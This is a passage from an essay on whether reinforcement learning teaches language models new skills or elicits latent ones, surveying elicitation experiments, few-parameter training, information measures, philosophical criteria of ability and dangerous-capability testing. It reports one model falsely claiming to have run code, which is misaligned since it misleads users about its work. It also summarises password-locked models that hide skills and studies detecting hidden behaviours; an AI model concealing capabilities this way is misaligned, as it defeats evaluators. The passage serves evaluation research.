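Borrowing 4% of the tokens is a large intervention. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model supplied about 250 tokens per answer, chosen separately for each problem. Simple rules that instead forced the base model to write reflective words such as "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places cut accuracy to below 5%.

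Forcing only the first word, "Alright", raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2% with no further help from the trained model. That increase is about a third of GRPO's, but the share is uncertain because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6% and the base model's unaided accuracy varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. "Alright" contains no mathematics, so any real improvement came from abilities the base model already had.

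### Demonstrating the primitives in a prompt

If a model needs only a reminder of the separate steps, examples of those steps should help it combine them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested 12 openly available models on nine combinations of two simple tasks, written in made-up notation. In one combination, an asterisk before two words means "give the opposites", so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words", so "* Rich Humble #" becomes "Proud Poor". The prompts contained 2 to 30 examples of each simple task and up to 10 of the combination.

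Accuracy rose with more examples of the combination but usually fell with more examples of the simple tasks. The models often performed only one of the two tasks, and adding examples of opposites made them more likely to give only the opposites. They seemed to match each question to the examples with similar symbols. Showing the intermediate step in the combined examples did not reliably help, but also putting the simple examples into this step-by-step layout, with symbols marking the missing steps, improved accuracy.

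A misleading prompt can keep a composition from appearing, so an unsuccessful prompt is weak evidence that the composition is absent. Success with the improved layout is also weak evidence that the composition was latent, because the layout marked where each skill belonged, which the models had failed to work out. Several of the models were from the first two Llama generations, so they are a poor guide to how current models respond to such prompts.

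### Behaviours hidden by training

Elicitation is easier to test on a behaviour that a model is known to have had. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations often restored a skill without the password. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues compared several methods on models of this kind, and fine-tuning worked best.

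RLVR can accidentally make a model stop producing behaviours it can still carry out. Zhou and Li followed a model through training on the Countdown number puzzle and measured the share of each puzzle's valid solutions it found in 320 attempts. The average fell from 33.7% at step 50 to 11.1% at step 275. In 28 cases, the model used a particular first number and operation at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given that opening, the later model completed a valid solution in 52.9% of attempts, slightly more than the 47.5% at step 50.

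By the rule of three, the later model's unaided success rate with each of these openings was probably below 1%. With four numbers and four operations there are at most 16 openings, so naming one takes at most 4 bits. This very small hint turned an unsampled behaviour into one that succeeded about half the time. But the hint was not general, because a program chose an opening known to allow a solution. Countdown solutions are also short, so the first operation settles much of the puzzle.

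More general changes recovered less. Asking the model for a different method raised its coverage of solutions from 11.1% to only 12.5%, even though it could carry out many of the missing solutions. Zhou and Li blended the weights in layers 20 to 28 with those from step 50, which raised coverage to 15.2% without lowering single-attempt accuracy. They describe this as a 37% increase, which is relative to the later model's low coverage. Blending restored about a fifth of the coverage that training had removed, though this figure is approximate because the measurements used different numbers of attempts. The step-50 model still used the lost openings, so blending in its weights may have put those openings back.

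These experiments show that a little help can recover a skill the model once had, but not that every skill a little training produces was already there.

### Training a handful of parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measured how many parameters a trainer has to change to elicit a capability. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny fraction of a model with billions of parameters.

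Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, applied a similar idea to RLVR. Their method changes each weight matrix only along its strongest directions, mixed in fixed random proportions. Training adjusts a few numbers shared across the matrices. Training 13 such numbers (26 bytes in total) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K word problems from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked answers raised it to only 83%.

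The 15-point gain probably overstates what the model learned, because the same untrained model scored 88.2% in the paper's other set-up. The results on harder problems are more impressive. Across six benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training only had to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, so the number needed depends heavily on how well pretraining has prepared a model for the task.

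These models all answered some questions correctly beforehand. Even on AIME 2024, the hardest of the six benchmarks for the model tested on them, its initial score was 3.3%. The biography model that improved after only 50 composite examples had already answered about a quarter of the questions correctly.

### Counting the added information

A small update can still carry something new. Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, which is far too little to store answers to GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. But it is plenty for a short rule. Expressed in bits, the interventions differ widely in size:

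| Intervention | Most information it could add | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First number and operation in Countdown | 4 bits for each puzzle | Below 1% to 53% |
| "Alright" as the first word | About 17 bits, once | 10.0% to 13.2% |
| 13 trained parameters | 208 bits, once | 40.3% to 50.1% |
| The trained model's token at 4% of positions | About 6,000 bits for each answer | 10.0% to 18.4% |

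The figures for words assume a vocabulary of up to about 130,000 tokens, and the last row also includes the choice of positions. A single prompt or training change that works for all problems is better evidence that a behaviour was latent than a change of the same size made separately for each problem, because a single general change cannot contain many separate solutions.

The reply to the objection is to compare what the intervention adds with what the task would require without the model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. The information a model θ contains about the task is then

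I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

where the last term is the length of the shortest program that can use the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or new parameters, so all three count on one scale. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks they tested, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. A program that did as well without a language model would presumably be far longer, so most of the necessary information was in the model.

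Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the measured lengths are upper bounds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no principled cutoff for "small". They count only the length of the finished program and leave out the search needed to find it. A password is short, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try an enormous number of possibilities. A trainer looking for a rare composition can face the same problem.

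Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count the information that a model absorbs from labelled examples. They record how badly the model predicts each example before training on it, subtract its average error on new examples after training, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σ_i (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss).

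Suppose two models start with a loss of 3 bits per example and end at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. If the first reaches 0.5 after ten examples and the second improves steadily throughout, the first has absorbed about 25 bits and the second about 1,250. The two models' starting and final scores match, but the first evidently needed to learn much less. Memorising random labels adds no bits to this total, because it doesn't improve predictions on new examples.

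*Bits That Count* (2026) applied this measure to tasks ranging from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Bringing out existing knowledge took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably, and sometimes a few bits from one example were enough. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?". The model already has a short list of candidate answers, such as "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2", so a few bits from one example can show which kind is wanted.

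This answers much of the objection, but a missing way of combining steps might also be on such a short list, even if the model has never used it. The result also depends on the training method, and the formula applies to training on labelled examples rather than on rewards for the model's own attempts.

Comparing the behaviour with a control avoids the need for a fixed cutoff. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a random fraction of the parameters in a LoRA add-on on examples of several behaviours. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was known to falsely claim, in response to some unusual prompts, that it had run code. Training 5% of the parameters on examples of this produced 64% of the effect of training them all. Training 5% on examples of angry outbursts or of recommending hard drugs, which an extensive prompt search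 had not found in the model, produced none of the effect. Training all the parameters did not distinguish the hidden behaviour from the others.

The comparison measures a model's tendency to do something more than its ability to do it. Gemma3-27b-it was already known to express distress in long conversations, and it learned to express distress with 5% of the parameters. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek. It can presumably write Greek, so needing more parameters does not show that a model lacked an ability.

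## Latent or absent: the criteria compared

How easily a behaviour appears after light training is only one test of whether a model already had it. Researchers also judge by sampling, by the model's preferred choices and by the kinds of mistakes it makes. These tests can disagree about the same model, so part of the dispute over reinforcement learning is about what "latent" should mean. Four cases bring out the differences:

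- A typist presses keys at random on a keyboard with 30 keys. The chance of typing a particular play of 100,000 characters is 30^−100,000, or about 10^−147,700.
- A person who doesn't know the code of a safe dials six digits. Each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it.
- A model often applies single string functions correctly but fails all 128 attempts at a problem that nests five of them. It may have weak steps that each succeed only 30% of the time. Or it may get 90% of single functions right but ignore the nesting.
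- Another model also fails all 128 attempts, until someone adds the line "Start with the innermost function and work outwards" to the prompt. It then solves 80% of such problems.

### Any chance at all

Under the broadest criterion, an ability is latent if the model has any chance of showing it. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff and fits one ordinary use of "able". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a "simple" sense of ability, which the philosopher Alfred Mele distinguished from one that requires more control. In the simple sense, people are able to do whatever they actually do, so anyone who rolls a six was able to roll it.

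Before the event, a claim of ability means more than this. *Abilities and Success* points out that someone who says "I can surf that wave" is claiming that surfing it is within their control, which a fluke would not show. The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and can't repeat it.

Language models make the difficulty worse, because they have some chance of writing any permitted text. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could by chance write anything a real language model writes, yet they hold that it has very few abilities. Yuan and colleagues remark that, with unlimited attempts, any reasonable model could in theory solve everything. If a chance of success were enough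 for ability, every base model would already have every ability, so training could not add any.

The mathematician Émile Borel, who used typing monkeys as an illustration in 1913, thought we should treat sufficiently improbable events as impossible. According to *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024), Borel called this principle "the only law of chance". In 1939 he set the limit for such events at 10^−6 on the human scale, 10^−15 on the terrestrial scale and 10^−50 on the cosmic scale. The probability of the typist's play is far below all three limits, and the probability for the safe is exactly at the human limit.

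Even short texts soon fall below these limits. In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (2024), Woodcock and Falletta calculated what typing monkeys could produce in a finite time. According to Yale Scientific, they estimated that a chimpanzee typing for its 30-year lifespan would have a 5% chance of producing "bananas" but only a 10^−25 chance of producing "I chimp, therefore I am".

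Critics of Borel's principle object that some event with a small probability always happens. *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* (Shafer, 2024) calls this problem the lottery paradox. Somebody's ticket wins, however unlikely each ticket was to win. Similarly, a language model's answer is almost always a text that had a negligible probability beforehand. Defenders usually reply that the principle covers only events singled out in advance. For a language model, that event is the behaviour in question, not the particular text.

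Borel's limits also depend on how many chances an event has to occur, so setting one means assuming a number of samples. A behaviour with a probability of 10^−6 is negligible for someone who asks a model ten questions a day. But if a model answered a billion requests a day, each with that probability of producing the behaviour, the behaviour would appear about 1,000 times daily.

### Success within a budget

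Wang and colleagues call a model "devoid" of a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. They also use a second threshold above their 2.3% cutoff, counting a problem as feasible if the model solves it in at least 12.5% of attempts, an average of one in eight. They call problems with success rates between the two thresholds "transitional".

The best argument for a budget is that a success nobody will ever sample makes no difference to a user, and a trainer can't reinforce it directly. A budget also makes it possible to test whether a composition is absent, because an experiment can show that a model failed 128 times but not that its chance of success is zero.

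Small changes in depth can move a model across these thresholds. If each step succeeds 30% of the time, one step is feasible, chains of two and three steps are transitional (9% and 2.7%), and at four steps the model counts as incapable (0.8%). The model works the same way at every depth, so the label changes only because the success rates multiply. The upper threshold is also less demanding than "feasible" suggests, since a model with a 12.5% success rate on a problem fails eight times in a row about a third of the time.

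The line also moves with price and hardware. A budget of k attempts yields at least one success on average up to a depth of about

ln(k) / ln(1/p),

where p is the success rate of each step. If attempts became ten times cheaper, the same money would reach about two steps deeper at p = 0.3 and about 22 steps deeper at p = 0.9. A model could therefore gain an ability without any change to its weights.

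Defenders of the criterion can reply that a claim about capability should include a computing budget, just as a boiling point needs a stated pressure. "This model fails this problem in 128 attempts, with this prompt and temperature" stays true when computing gets cheaper. Wang and colleagues define their categories relative to a computing budget, and Yuan and colleagues chose about 1,000 attempts as a practically meaningful number. The reply works, but defenders who make it give up the unqualified claim that the model lacks the capability. Someone else could also choose a larger budget and call the same behaviour latent.

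The safe example shows that enough guesses can amount to a real ability. Trying all million codes would take a person about 116 days at ten seconds each, but a machine that tried ten codes a second would finish in about 28 hours. We would ordinarily say that a burglar with such a machine can open the safe, even though no single guess shows any skill. This depends on the door opening when the code is right, because someone who had to pick out the right code without trying the door would gain nothing from a million guesses.

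### The preferred option, and the cost of bringing it out

A composition is latent under the ranking criterion if the model ranks the right option first at every step, so that greedy decoding finds the composition without any training. This is a natural criterion for anyone who thinks that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model's distribution, the view behind Karan and Du's power sampling.

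For the model with weak steps, the result depends on whether any single wrong answer is more probable than the right one. The criterion is also very strict. A model fails it if the right option ranks second at even one step, although training might need to correct only that one choice.

Elicitation that takes little computing power allows for such corrections. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a model succeeds after fine-tuning that takes very little computing power compared with its original training, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. They propose the computing power needed as a natural proxy for how hard the ability is to elicit. The reasoning is the same as in the elicitation studies.

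The size of a hint is not enough to decide whether an ability is latent. The safe's six-digit code carries 20 bits of information, and telling the person the code makes success certain. The line about starting with the innermost function could carry well over 100 bits, but it helps with every nested problem and contains none of their answers. Size alone would make opening the safe the better candidate for a latent ability, even though the code is the whole solution and opens only that safe.

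### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has an ability if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" to do the task. They count a model as trying when its output is best explained as directed at the task, without assuming that the model has intentions. The conditions include the prompt and the sampling method, because Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and weights alone.

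They propose a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the prompt had said "Whatever I ask, output 57", the answer would be correct but would fail the test, because it would not change with the numbers. To evaluate an ability, the tester collects answers under several sets of conditions, discards those that fail the test, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds in the rest.

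Of the two versions of the model that fails at depth five, the one with weak steps attempts the composition and nearly always fails, so it lacks the ability. The one that ignores the nesting may give the same answer when the tester replaces the outer function. If so, its answers aren't attempts at the composition, and the tester has to discard them. If that rules out every answer, the tester can't judge whether the model has the ability. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model attempts the task on only a narrow range of questions.

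Whether a model has an ability also depends on how reliably it must succeed. In Wang and colleagues' example, training raises the success rate on a five-step chain to 17%, which they count as feasible. A model that fails five times out of six when it tries is hardly reliable, so under Harding and Sharadin's criterion it might still lack the ability after training. Harding and Sharadin don't specify a required success rate, but requiring perfection would be too strict. In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good golfer misses an easy putt but presumably still has the ability to make it.

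A more serious problem arises if a model can't try at all. Harding and Sharadin consider training so effective that a model never attempts to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems better to say that the training removed the ability. One amendment from the philosophical literature requires the agent to have a practically available action that would bring about the result if the agent tried it.

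The safe example raises a problem for this amendment. Dialling the right six digits seems to be an available action, and it would open the door, so the person would count as able to open the safe. Kenny's example of a pack of cards helps to explain why this sounds wrong. Someone picking from cards laid face down can pick a card that is red or black on request, but can't pick a red one on request. Similarly, the person at the safe can dial a six-digit code on request, but not the right one.

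For language models, Harding and Sharadin treat practical availability as a matter of degree and measure it by the total probability of the outputs that count as performing the action. By this measure, dialling the safe's right code has an availability of only one in a million. This avoids crediting the person with the ability, but it brings back the question of how much probability is enough.

### The steps and a way to combine them

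Yuan and colleagues count a skill as new only if it involves a novel strategy and success on previously unsolvable problems. When they classify errors, they assess the strategy separately from the result, so an incorrect answer that follows the nesting but gets one function wrong still counts as appropriate compositional behaviour. This suggests a criterion under which a model has a composition if it has the primitives and a working way to combine them, even if it seldom finishes without a mistake.

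Unlike a success rate, this criterion explains why the model fails. The model with weak steps already has the composition and needs more accurate steps, while the model that ignores the nesting needs a procedure it doesn't use. A trainer who knew the cause could choose the right practice for each.

A model can meet one half of Yuan and colleagues' definition of a new skill without meeting the other. If getting better at individual steps brings a five-step chain within the sampling budget, the model solves a previously unsolvable problem without a novel strategy. Wang and colleagues call that a genuinely new capability, but it would not be a new skill under Yuan and colleagues' full definition.

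Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead treat composition as a case of "strategy improvement", in which training strengthens a reasoning pattern the model already has, and conclude that reinforcement learning does not induce entirely new behaviours. They disagree with Yuan and colleagues partly because the two studies' experimental results differ and partly because they classify strategies differently. A model that learns to chain its steps reliably has either a new strategy or an improved old one, depending on how finely we divide strategies, and neither study offers a measure of how different a strategy must be to count as new.

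### Where the criteria part

The table shows whether each case counts as having the ability in question. "Safe" means being able to open the safe, and the budget is 128 attempts.

| Criterion | Typist | Safe | Weak steps | Ignores nesting | Needs one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success within the budget | No | No | No | No | Only with the line |
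| Right option preferred at each step | No | No | Depends on the wrong options | No | Probably only with the line |
| Low cost of elicitation | No | No, if the help must be general | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested | Yes |
| Reliable success when trying | No | No | No | Nothing to judge | Yes |
| Primitives and a way to combine them | No | Only if finding the code doesn't count | Yes | No | Yes, unless the line supplied the way |

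The typist has no ability to write the play except under the criterion of any positive probability. The more important disagreements are about the models, and the criteria differ most on the model with weak steps. That model fails the budget test and the trying test but meets the last criterion. A supporter of the sharpening view can therefore call its composition latent, while Wang and colleagues call it absent, without disagreeing about any measurement.

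A model that seems to ignore the nesting in a question may handle it once someone finds the right line to add to the prompt. A tester who has tried only the plain question can't tell whether the model needs such a line or lacks the ability. A conclusion that the ability is absent therefore depends on which prompts the tester has tried.

The verdict in the last column depends on what the line does. Harding and Sharadin distinguish prompts that get a model to attempt a task, such as those containing worked examples, from prompts that make its attempts more successful, such as chain-of-thought prompts. If the model had ignored the nesting, the line may have made it attempt the composition for the first time. But the line also describes the procedure, so an opponent could say that it supplied the missing way of combining the steps. A vaguer instruction, such as "Take your time", would be better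 evidence that the model already had the procedure.

### Reporting a degree

A tester can avoid many of these disputes by reporting how available a behaviour is instead of calling it latent or absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that control over an action may come in degrees, and describes Romy Jaster's view that an ability requires success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which the agent intends to act. Researchers can measure a proportion and let others decide whether it is high enough for their purpose.

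A single success rate is not enough, however. In *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, Kikkert distinguishes between local control, which separates the exercise of an ability from lucky success, and the availability of an act across a variety of circumstances. Suppose one model solves a problem 80% of the time under one of 25 phrasings and never under the others, while another solves it 3.2% of the time under all 25. Their average success rates are equal, but only the first model becomes reliable once someone finds the right phrasing among the 25.

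Even together, the two measurements can miss a difference that matters for training. A chain of 20 steps that each succeed half the time has almost the same probability of success as a guess at the safe's code, about 20 selection bits in each case. Practice on short chains may make the long chain reliable if the steps share a procedure, but practice on other safes will never help with this one. A report on a composition would therefore be more useful if it also recorded which kinds of help the tester tried and how much each raised the success rate.

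### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The choice of criterion matters when developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model shows them in any situation. Taken literally, this would bring back the criterion of any positive probability, and every language model would fail. A usable threshold must account for how many attempts people will make and how much harm one success could do.

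It also has to account for whether an attacker can recognise a success. If a program can check automatically whether an attack on a computer system works, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is dangerous, because 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one success. The same success rate is much less useful for a laboratory procedure if every wrong answer wastes weeks of work. As with the safe, the relevant limit is the number of attempts someone can check, which may be far smaller than the number they can generate.

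Testers also need to separate refusal from inability. Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers, mostly changes how often the model attempts harmful tasks and doesn't change how often it succeeds when it tries. A tester who counted refusals as failures could mistake a hidden ability, like those of the password-locked models, for an absent one. How often a model tries still matters for ordinary use, so Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring and reporting that too.

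Which system to test also depends on how the developer releases the model. Harding and Sharadin describe a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The model behind the filter keeps its general ability, but the deployed system lacks that ability. If people can use the model only through the filter, testing the whole system is the best guide to immediate risk. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, so the developer has to test the model alone.

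The difference between latent and absent also matters less when a model's weights are published, because an attacker can fine-tune the model or apply reinforcement learning to it. The staged-training experiments show that a model can learn some compositions that it never produced in testing. The harm to a victim is the same whether the training revealed the ability or created it, so the risk depends on how much data, skill and computing power the training takes.

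A developer who reports only that a model "lacks" a dangerous capability leaves out how the model was tested and what the tests found. It would be more informative to report, for example, that the model produced no working attack in 1,000 attempts under each of 20 phrasings, which puts its average success rate below about 0.015%. The developer could then give the model's success rate after a stated amount of fine-tuning.
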